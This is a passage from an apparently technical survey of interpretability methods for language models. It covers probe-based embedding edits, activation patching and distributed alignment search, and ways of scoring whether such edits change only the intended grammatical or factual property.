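### The 2022 results

Tucker and colleagues tested four versions of the smaller BERT, with separate depth and distance probes for each layer. They also trained the probes for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with 30 in 2021. The longer training improved the probes even without dropout, so the effect of dropout is best measured by comparing the new probes with and without it.

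In the masked-word model, altering embeddings using depth probes trained without dropout had little or no effect on predictions for the Coordination sentences. Using depth probes trained with 40% of the embedding coordinates masked shifted the model's verb predictions in the expected direction, though distance probes had larger effects.

The question-answering model also responded to the parse. One new set of 256 prompts included "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer starts with "the men" if both groups were tall, and with "the women" if only the women were. When Tucker and colleagues edited layer 2 using ordinary distance probes, the choice of parse changed the model's predictions by at most 2%. Using probes trained with 50% masking increased that change to roughly 20%.

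Effects were smaller on the relative clause and NP/VP prompts, the two kinds used in 2021, so the new sentences explain part of the difference from the earlier null result. But on all three kinds of prompt, depth probes had larger average effects with any amount of dropout than with none.

Dropout made the probes less accurate at recovering parse trees, so better parsing can't explain the difference. Larger edits could explain part of it, because the comparison matched the probes' final losses but not how far the embeddings moved.

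Another experiment makes it less likely that the edits merely disturbed the model. Tucker and colleagues used 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", in which the choice between "was" and "were" determines the answer. When they edited the embeddings at layer 4 towards the correct parse, the model's answers improved, usually more with dropout probes than with ordinary ones. Random damage would be unlikely to improve the answers. The improvement depends on having the correct parse in advance, which the experimenters took from their sentence template.

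### Two models that did not respond

The remaining two models predicted whether one sentence follows from another. One was trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and HANS, a set designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. In one example, Tucker and colleagues tested whether the models would infer that the keys were green from "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green". This follows if "which are green" describes the keys, but not if it describes the cabinets.

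Both models always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. No combination of dropout rate and stopping loss shifted their probabilities by more than 1%. This is weak evidence that they ignore syntax, because they might give the same answer even to sentences with only one possible parse. The edits also changed only the embeddings of the first sentence in each pair. By the layer of the edit, the embeddings of the second sentence could already contain information about the first. However, edits to the question-answering model had an effect despite the same limitation.

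Another test used 486 prompts from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced." The MNLI model scored 50%, again by always answering that the second sentence followed, and the model trained on both datasets scored 99%. Supplying the correct parse changed neither score significantly. The model at 99% had almost no room to improve, so imposing a wrong parse would have been a better test. The MNLI model had plenty of room to improve and didn't, which is the study's strongest evidence that a model doesn't use the parse.

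### The cost of editing every copy

Editing an embedding with a probe that uses every copy also changes copies that the model doesn't use. This moves the embedding further than necessary and can damage other information. In the 288-prompt experiment, the probes with the most dropout became less helpful when the search continued to the lowest loss. Tucker and colleagues suspected that these edits had produced embeddings unlike any the model normally computes.

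The small validation set that they used to choose a layer shows the same problem. With 30% dropout, the score at layer 4 fell from 75.8 to 67.2 when they lowered the stopping loss from 0.3 to 0.05. Without dropout, it fell only from 73.4 to 71.9. (The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.)

Dropout can also train a probe to use information that only correlates with the property. In the example with (3, −2, 3), masking 40% of the coordinates hides both copies of the subject's number but leaves the nearest noun's number visible in about one batch in ten. In those batches, the probe predicts best from the nearest noun, which usually has the same number as the subject. An edit based on this probe would change the nearest noun's number too. If a model used only the nearest noun, the edit could change its verb, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude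 that the model used the subject. So although dropout makes false null results less likely, it can make false positives more likely.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Even an edit that changes the copy the model normally uses can leave the output unchanged if another part of the model compensates. Suppose the invented model uses the third coordinate only when the first is zero. Removing either copy alone, which gives (0, −2, 3) or (3, −2, 0), doesn't change the verb. Only removing both copies, which gives (0, −2, 0), shows that the model depends on the subject's number.

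Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe such a case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (units that carry information between positions) help produce the name. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

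Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in tests on the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To use this method, the experimenter must already know which heads are the main ones.

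In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that such components switch on in response to damage. They studied four decoders with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. When they changed these neurons by controlled amounts, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later directions changed roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 moved against the neurons' signal, and many already opposed the correct answer before any edit. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, so the answer changes less than it otherwise would. The opposition would hide the edit's effect completely only if it cancelled that effect exactly.

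The same experiments show that common ways of removing a signal are not equivalent. Ahmad and colleagues place every edit on a scale from 1, the original value, to −1, the value from the opposite statement. The position of zero or a neuron's average on this scale varies between statements, so two experimenters who both claim to have removed a signal may have made edits of very different strengths. The evidence covers only true-or-false answers, plus a smaller test of GPT-2 on the name task.

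Compensation can also begin in the very next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven decoder families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer add part of it back. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

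An edit along a reversed direction might therefore disappear one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this could be why researchers often need very large edits to steer a model. They scaled a layer's whole contribution and did not edit grammatical properties, so it remains untested whether the reversal produces null results for syntax. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and they did not test BERT.

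### Conditions for believing a null result

A test can detect that a model uses a property only if changing that property can change the measured output. The experimenter should first check that unambiguous versions of the sentences produce different outputs, as Hanna and Mueller did. The measure also has to be sensitive enough to show the change. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a null result after using LEACE to remove information about negation from BERT, and attributes it to an initial accuracy of 96.3%. Accuracy that high can still fall considerably, but it may not reveal a weaker preference for the right answer. Averaging across layers can also hide an effect. On another negation task in the same study, the average over the deeper layers showed no harm, although removal at layer 6 alone lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

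The edit must also remove the old value. A new probe trained on edited embeddings like (3, −2, −3) could still recover the original number from the first coordinate, which would show that the edit was incomplete. Experimenters should run the same check on the other words in the sentence and on later layers, where the model may restore the old value.

A positive control is the best safeguard against a faulty procedure. It applies the same kind of probe, search and stopping rule to a model known to use the property. If that model's output changes, a null result in another model is more convincing. The edits should also be realistic in size. Solinsky and Pakhomov first screened features using gradients, which predict the effect of a tiny change. For nouns inside a relative clause, this screen found only one of three plural features, although all three strongly affected the verb when changed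 by a realistic amount.

The experimenter should report the largest effect the test could have missed and compare it with the difference between two unambiguous sentences. A shift below 1% is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property if the unambiguous sentences also differ by less than 1%, but much stronger evidence if they differ by 60%.

Searching for backup circuits can reduce the remaining doubt. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched what was left and found no strong, compact backup. The search could still have missed a backup that was spread across many more connections or that appears only with different sentences.

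## Taking the counterfactual value from another sentence

In the edits described so far, the experimenter usually has to decide how far to move the embedding, and a poor choice can spoil the test. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes the new value from another sentence instead. The experimenter runs the model on a source sentence with the other value of the property and stores one of its embeddings. They then run the model on the base sentence, copy the stored embedding into the same place, and let the later layers finish the computation.

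### Copying the whole embedding

Suppose the base is "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and the source is "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door". If the experimenter copies the source's embedding at the blank into the base after BERT's last layer, the prediction becomes the same as for the source, because BERT computes it from that embedding alone. Replacing the embedding of "boy" with that of "boys" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word in the sentence. Both interventions change "locks" to "lock" in any model that predicts the correct verb in both sentences, regardless of how it does so.

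Copying at a middle layer reveals more about where the information is. If copying the embedding at the blank after layer 8 changes the verb, the information that distinguishes the two sentences has reached the blank by then. But that information may not be grammatical number. "Boys" is a different token from "boy", with its own frequency and associations, and the copied vector may carry traces of all of these.

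A less closely matched source sentence makes the problem worse. In the two-coordinate example, "The boys with the key" has the embedding (−3, 2). Replacing (3, −2) with this whole embedding reverses the number of both nouns, so the experimenter can't tell which reversal changed the verb.

### Copying part of it

To change only one property, the experimenter can copy just the component along one direction. If b is the base embedding, s the source embedding and a a vector of length one, the new embedding is

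b′ = b + (a·s − a·b) a

With a = (1, 0), b = (3, −2) and s = (−3, 2), this gives (−3, −2). The subject is now plural and the nearest noun has not changed. Unlike AlterRep's, this formula has no α, because the source sentence determines the size of the new component.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a way to find such directions. DAS starts with a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and compares the model's output with the output that the hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to reduce the difference, while the model's weights stay fixed. If a were (1, 1)/√2 in the example above, the swap would give (2, −3) and the model would still predict "locks". The hypothesis predicts "lock", so training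 would turn a in a direction that makes "lock" more likely.

A property may need more than one direction. In general, DAS learns a rotation R of the whole embedding and swaps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates:

b′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rb + P₁Rs)

P₁ keeps the coordinates that come from the source and P₀ keeps the rest. R⁻¹ then rotates the result back, so the later layers receive an ordinary embedding. The experimenter chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

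Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. From inputs x₁ and x₂, it computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Taking x₁ from the source should produce "true", since both inputs are then 1. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", because h₁ mixes the two inputs. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees separates them again. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

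The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base–source pairs for which the model's output after the swap matches the prediction. With the rotation, the tiny network scores 100%. Copying h₁ without rotating scores 94%, because it fails for only one of the 16 pairs. Most pairs should produce "false" anyway, so a high IIA means little unless the experimenter knows what a wrong alignment would score.

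### What DAS needs that a probe does not

Like a probe, DAS requires labelled sentences. It also requires pairs of sentences, a hypothesis that predicts the output after every swap, and access to the upper part of the model, because the gradient passes through it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this strategy as "what-then-where", meaning that the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for it.

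This extra supervision makes a positive result less surprising. A probe learns only from the labels, but DAS is trained to change the model's verb, so its success on the training pairs is weak evidence. Still, one direction has to work for every pair, and the source sentence determines how far each embedding moves, so an edit that always pushed towards "are" would fail whenever the source was singular. The evidence is stronger if the direction also works on new sentences and fails where it should under the hypothesis.

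Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of the smaller BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, although this was the best of three runs and was measured on the training pairs.

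A second rotation split the apparent "taxi entails car" variable into one part for each word's identity, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 98%. BERT had stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A perfect IIA had therefore not been enough to establish what the subspace encoded.

### Grammar in CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of choosing a single direction, using 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", the source is "The authors near the senators", and a successful swap makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". They trained on 400 examples per task, using each sentence in a pair as both base and source, and tested on 100 others.

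Their score is the change in the log-odds between the two words:

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ]

where p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. Zero means no effect, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 2.7. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the position in the sentence where the swap worked best, and then averaged over layers.

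They also checked whether a method could produce effects that have nothing to do with grammar. In this control, they replaced the two target words with "dog" and "give", so that DAS had to make the model predict "dog" for one value and "give" for the other. Selectivity is the score on the real words minus the score on the arbitrary ones. These are the averages for the largest model:

| How the direction was chosen | Score | Selectivity |
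|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two average embeddings | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but subtracting the control removes about three-quarters of it. The probe's selectivity is higher than its score because its swaps tended to move "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's output during training.

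Copying the whole embedding provides another comparison. It scored only 4.20 on average, although the whole embedding includes everything that DAS could copy. The size of the gap depends on the task:

| Sentence opening (base/source difference in brackets) | Words compared | DAS | Probe | Whole embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The [guard/guards] behind the managers | is/are | 4.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
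| I know [that/who] the uncle grabbed food in front of | him/full stop | 12.97 | 6.57 | 6.69 |
| While the students dressed [comma/no comma] the comedian | was/for | 16.11 | 2.52 | 3.99 |
| [While the/The] lawyers lost the plans | they/full stop | 18.25 | 2.52 | 5.42 |

For subject–verb agreement, the three methods give nearly the same result, which is good evidence that one direction contains most of the information these models use to choose the verb. In the last two tasks, DAS shifts the preference three or four times as far as using the source's own embedding does, so intervening along the direction must do something other than copy the source's value.

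### Facts in RAVEL

Meaning is harder to separate into parts, because one word is associated with many facts. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a method can change one fact about something and leave the others alone. They used Llama2-7B, a decoder with 7 billion parameters, and a dataset covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each category.

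For example, suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the part of the embedding that holds the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The table gives the average of the two scores, in per cent, for entities or prompts that were not used in training.

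| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that never changed any answer would score 50, so swapping the whole embedding is worse than doing nothing. Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute, and its edits often change other attributes too. When Huang and colleagues swapped the direction it had learned for a city's continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS is also trained to keep the other answers the same, which accounts for its higher scores. All the scores are slightly too high, because each comes from whichever of 32 layers did best on the test data.

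Even multi-task DAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. This suggests that the model stores these attributes together, although a better method might separate them. The results also varied by layer. For a city's country, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

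### Filler–gap constructions

DAS can fit arbitrary outputs, so a direction learned from one kind of sentence is more convincing when it also works on another. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which comes at the front of its clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object. Many theories of syntax treat the following constructions as instances of one underlying pattern, and Boguraev and colleagues asked whether the models do too.

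| Construction | With a filler | Without | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
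| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy |

They learned one direction for each layer and each position from the filler onwards. In the main experiment, they trained on all the constructions except one and tested on the one left out. They also tested the directions on two controls with no filler or gap. One was subject–verb agreement, and the other compared "ran", which can end a sentence, with "liked", which needs an object. A direction that only made a full stop more likely would also work on the second control.

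In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the filler–gap constructions than on either control at every position, including the words "the" and "man", which are the same with and without a filler. The difference at these two words must have reached them through attention, so the direction there can't simply encode the identity of the filler word.

The size of the effect depended on whether the training sentences included the construction and whether they matched the test sentences in animacy ("who" or "what"). The averages below come from a regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The scores use the same log-odds scale as CausalGym and are for the best layer at each position.

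| Test sentences | At "the" | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 3.97 | 11.55 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.45 | 10.83 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 2.55 | 7.09 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 1.83 | 6.77 |

At the verb, leaving out the construction made almost no difference, but changing the animacy did. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where one sentence influences the processing of the next more strongly if they share words. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, because in several constructions changing the animacy also changes the expected word from "him" to "it". A direction trained to lower the probability of "him" is then tested on a different word.

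They then trained on one construction at a time. Directions from common constructions tended to work somewhat better on other constructions, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on others. Relative clauses and topicalization were clear exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common construction, with 504 examples in a corpus of 16,622 sentences, but their directions did not transfer broadly. Topicalization had only six examples but benefited little from the other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute these exceptions to grammatical differences, such as topicalization's use of a full phrase as its filler. That is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they tested only seven constructions.

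Directions learned from one clause also transferred poorly to longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked as far as "nurse", where nothing yet indicates a second clause, then lost most of their effect at "said" and regained some of it by "liked". The models therefore don't seem to use a single mechanism for every filler and gap.

The larger models gave similar results, which makes this some of the best evidence that decoders share a representation across constructions. The sentences were all in English and came from templates, so it is still unclear whether the same directions work in ordinary text.

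Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a shared representation also develops with less training data. They applied DAS to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child hears by around age 12. They compared questions with topicalization at many stages of training and concluded that the model may develop a shared mechanism that still depends on the particular words. They found that the model needed far more data than children, who show sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months.

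A study of when a mechanism emerges needs an untrained model for comparison. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had some effect on filler–gap sentences even in a Pythia model that still had its random starting weights.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a swap can change the output as predicted without using the model's normal route. Suppose an embedding has two extra coordinates, u and v. The coordinate u is 3 for singular subjects and −3 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The coordinate v is zero in every ordinary sentence, but a negative value would make the model produce a plural verb. So neither coordinate normally carries the subject's number to the verb.

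Now suppose we swap along the direction halfway between them, a = (1, 1)/√2. The base has (u, v) = (3, 0) and the source has (−3, 0), so the swap gives (0, −3). Because v is now negative, the verb becomes plural. A difference in u, which the model does not use, has activated the normally dormant v. Copying both coordinates from the source would give (−3, 0) and leave the verb unchanged.

This can also explain how swapping one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole embedding. Suppose the next step of the model is a weighted sum with weights r, and let d = s − b. Copying the whole embedding changes the sum by r·d. The best single direction changes it by

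(r·d + ‖r‖‖d‖) / 2

which is larger unless r and d point the same way. To get the extra effect, the swap has to move the embedding in ways in which the two sentences don't differ. The large DAS scores in CausalGym's last two tasks are what one would expect from this, although they don't prove that a dormant pathway was responsible. For agreement, where DAS and the whole embedding score about the same, there is little extra effect to explain.

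In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a researcher who applied it strictly would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

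The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that a subspace is faithful to the model, but they don't reject subspace swaps in general, and Wu and colleagues agree that the examples have advanced the field. An experimenter can at least report the effect of copying the whole embedding and treat any larger effect from swapping only a subspace with suspicion. Subspace swaps can also combine components that never occur together in ordinary embeddings, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

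### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but its definition would allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm. We would then learn nothing about the network from a perfect alignment.

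The two-coordinate model gives a sense of how this can happen. It chooses the verb from the subject's number, x₁. A rival algorithm could first check whether the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, and then use the nearest noun's number to work out the subject's. It gives the right verb for every sentence, but the model doesn't work that way. Now define a non-linear map

z₁ = x₁ · sign(x₂)  
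z₂ = x₂

where z₁ is positive if the two nouns have the same number. Take "The boy with the keys", (3, −2), as the base and "The boy with the key", (3, 2), as the source. Their mapped versions are (−3, −2) and (3, 2). Swapping z₁ gives (3, −2), and mapping back gives (−3, −2), so the model predicts "lock". This is what the rival algorithm predicts, since the nouns now "have the same number" and the nearest one is plural.

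The same calculation works for every pair, so the rival algorithm has an IIA of 100%, and testing new sentences would not expose the error. No linear swap can achieve this, because swapping along one direction changes x₁ by at most 2 here, which is too little to make 3 negative. Copying the whole embedding leaves x₁ at 3. The non-linear map succeeds because it computes part of the rival algorithm itself, much as a flexible probe can learn to parse.

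The obvious answer is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes models encode information linearly, and that without this assumption there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Some independent evidence supports the assumption for grammar, including the large effects that Hao and Linzen obtained by editing linear directions for number, but the assumption may not hold for other properties.

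Linear maps can also produce false alignments. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed their task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the larger layer had more accidental patterns to exploit. The embeddings of large language models have thousands of coordinates, so even a linear result needs to be compared with one from an untrained model of the same size.

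## Checking that only the intended property changed

Properties of ordinary sentences tend to occur together, so an edit aimed at one property can easily change another. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a probe for the subject's number has learned the direction (0.8, 0.6). It gives the embedding (3, −2) a score of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, where a positive score means "singular". Reflecting the embedding across the probe's boundary, as AlterRep does with α = 1, gives (1.08, −3.44), with a score of −1.2. The probe's output is now "plural", but the first coordinate is still positive, so the model still predicts "locks". The edit has also unintentionally made the nearest noun more strongly plural.

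In a sentence without an attractor, the same probe leads to the opposite mistake. The embedding for "The boy with the key" changes from (3, 2) to (−2.76, −2.32), which represents both nouns as plural. A model that used only the nearest noun would change its verb, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject.

### Why a probe learns a tilted direction

A probe may use the nearest noun even when doing so doesn't make it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe may give weight to correlated coordinates even if the target property has its own coordinates and these are enough to classify every training example correctly.

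The reason is the margin, which is the distance between the probe's boundary and the closest training example. Support vector machines look for the largest margin, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on examples that a linear boundary can separate. Suppose a probe trains on these four embeddings:

| Embedding | Subject | Distance from the boundary, direction (1, 0) | Distance from the boundary, direction (0.8, 0.6) |
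|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | singular | 3 | 1.2 |
| (−3, 2) | plural | 3 | 1.2 |
| (0.6, 1.2) | singular | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (−0.6, −1.2) | plural | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both directions classify all four correctly, but the margin is 0.6 for the first and 1.2 for the second, which is the largest possible. The last two embeddings cause the tilt because they encode the subject's number only weakly and come from sentences where the nearest noun agrees with the subject. The proof requires the correlation to hold only for the examples closest to the boundary, so a few such sentences in a large training set are enough.

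Kumar and colleagues also prove that when INLP uses a probe like this, its first projection mixes the two properties in a way that later projections can't undo. To measure the practical effect, they trained classifiers only on examples that shared the same value of a given property, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, and the property was the author's gender or race. The classifiers used RoBERTa embeddings and stayed frozen during the removal.

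Deleting a property that a classifier doesn't use should leave its accuracy unchanged. But when the property was correlated with the task in the data given to INLP, the contradiction classifier was reduced to random guessing, and the accuracy of the two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early was not a safe remedy, because in an artificial task where the property was sentence length, the classifier depended more on length after several rounds of removal than it had at the start.

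In amnesic probing, an experimenter would mistake such a loss of accuracy for evidence that the classifier used the property. The random-direction control might not prevent this, because removing a random direction is unlikely to reduce accuracy as much as removing one partly aligned with the information the task needs.

Kumar and colleagues suggest running this experiment as a routine check on any removal method. It is a negative control, and complements the positive control described earlier. They also propose a score that can be applied to the probe itself before any edit:

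spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

For the subject's number, A is the probe's accuracy on sentences where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. A* is the accuracy, on the same sentences, of a clean probe trained only on sentences whose nearest nouns were all singular or all plural. If the two accuracies are 60% and 90%, the score is 0.33. A score of zero doesn't prove that a probe is clean. The tilted probe above is right about (3, −2), and its fault would show only on sentences such as (1, −2), where its output is −0.4.

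### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues accept that correlated properties are a problem. But they object that critics had tested only methods that remove a property, then used the results to argue against causal probing in general. They therefore developed a way to measure any edit, whether it removes a property or reverses it.

They measure the effects of an edit with validation probes, which aren't used to make the edit. In their study of BERT, they trained these probes on 40% of the sentences and the probes that guide the edits on another 40%, and kept the rest for testing. For the validation probes, they also discarded sentences until the subject's number and the nearest noun's number were statistically independent, so that a probe would gain nothing by using one to predict the other. They left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, since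 experimenters often can't avoid it.

Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the values of that property after the edit, and P* the ideal probabilities. The distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a reversal,

completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

where P* gives the new value a probability of 1. If the property has two values, completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new one. For removal, P* gives all k values the same probability, and

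completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P, P*)

The factor k / (k − 1) stretches the scale so that it still runs from 0 to 1.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed a different property. It compares a second validation probe's probabilities before the edit, Q, with those after it, Q′:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q′, Q) / m

Here m is the largest change that was possible from Q. With two values, it equals the larger of the two original probabilities.

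Suppose that after a reversal the first probe gives the new value a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe's probability that the nearest noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This change is 0.3 and the largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.625.

The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / (0.9 + 0.625) = 0.74

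Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness close to 0, so its reliability is also close to 0.

To score the two faulty edits from the start of this section, suppose each validation probe uses only the correct coordinate, x, and assigns "singular" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

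| Original | Edited | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | (1.08, −3.44) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| (3, 2) | (−2.76, −2.32) | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both edits would have passed a check using the probe that guided them. Scoring completeness and selectivity separately also shows which wrong conclusion to expect. An edit with low completeness can hide the model's use of a property, while one with low selectivity can make the model seem to use a property that it ignores.

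### Six methods compared

Canby and colleagues applied the scores to subject–verb agreement in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences similar to "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and editing the embedding at the blank. They compared six methods:

- AlterRep
- three gradient-based methods: FGSM, which takes a single step; PGD, which takes 40 smaller ones; and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks
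- two removal methods: INLP and RLACE, which sets a classifier against a projection that tries to hide the property from it

Each method has a setting that controls the strength of the edit, such as α for AlterRep or the number of directions for INLP. Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at the strength that made the method most reliable.

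| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

PGD and INLP are similarly reliable, but for opposite reasons. PGD changes the subject's number but also disturbs the nearest noun's. INLP disturbs the nearest noun's number less, but the validation probe still predicts the subject's number with fairly high confidence.

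All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD had the best overall scores, both in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers, where the information still has to pass through many non-linear steps before the prediction. Yet Hao and Linzen reversed most of BERT's verbs with linear edits at layer 8 when they edited every word in the sentence, not just the blank. A linear edit can therefore work well in a middle layer even if it scores lower than a non-linear one.

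High reliability in an early layer also doesn't mean that the edit will affect the verb. The removal experiments by Lasri and colleagues suggest that later layers can restore grammatical number at the blank, so they might undo an edit at layer 4 that scored well with the validation probes.

Canby and colleagues checked the effect on the model's predictions only in the last layer. BERT originally preferred the right verb in 98.62% of the sentences. With AlterRep, it preferred the wrong verb almost every time at most strengths. The gradient methods could have as large an effect, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. For most methods, more reliable settings had larger effects on the model's choice of verb, which Canby and colleagues take as a sign that reliability measures something useful.

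The link came mostly from completeness, so it is weak evidence about whether the selectivity score is any good. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison of removal and reversal, because about 70% of the subjects were singular. A model that lost all information about number and always chose a singular verb would still be right about 70% of the time. Perfect removal might therefore lower accuracy by less than 30 points, while perfect reversal could lower it by almost 99.

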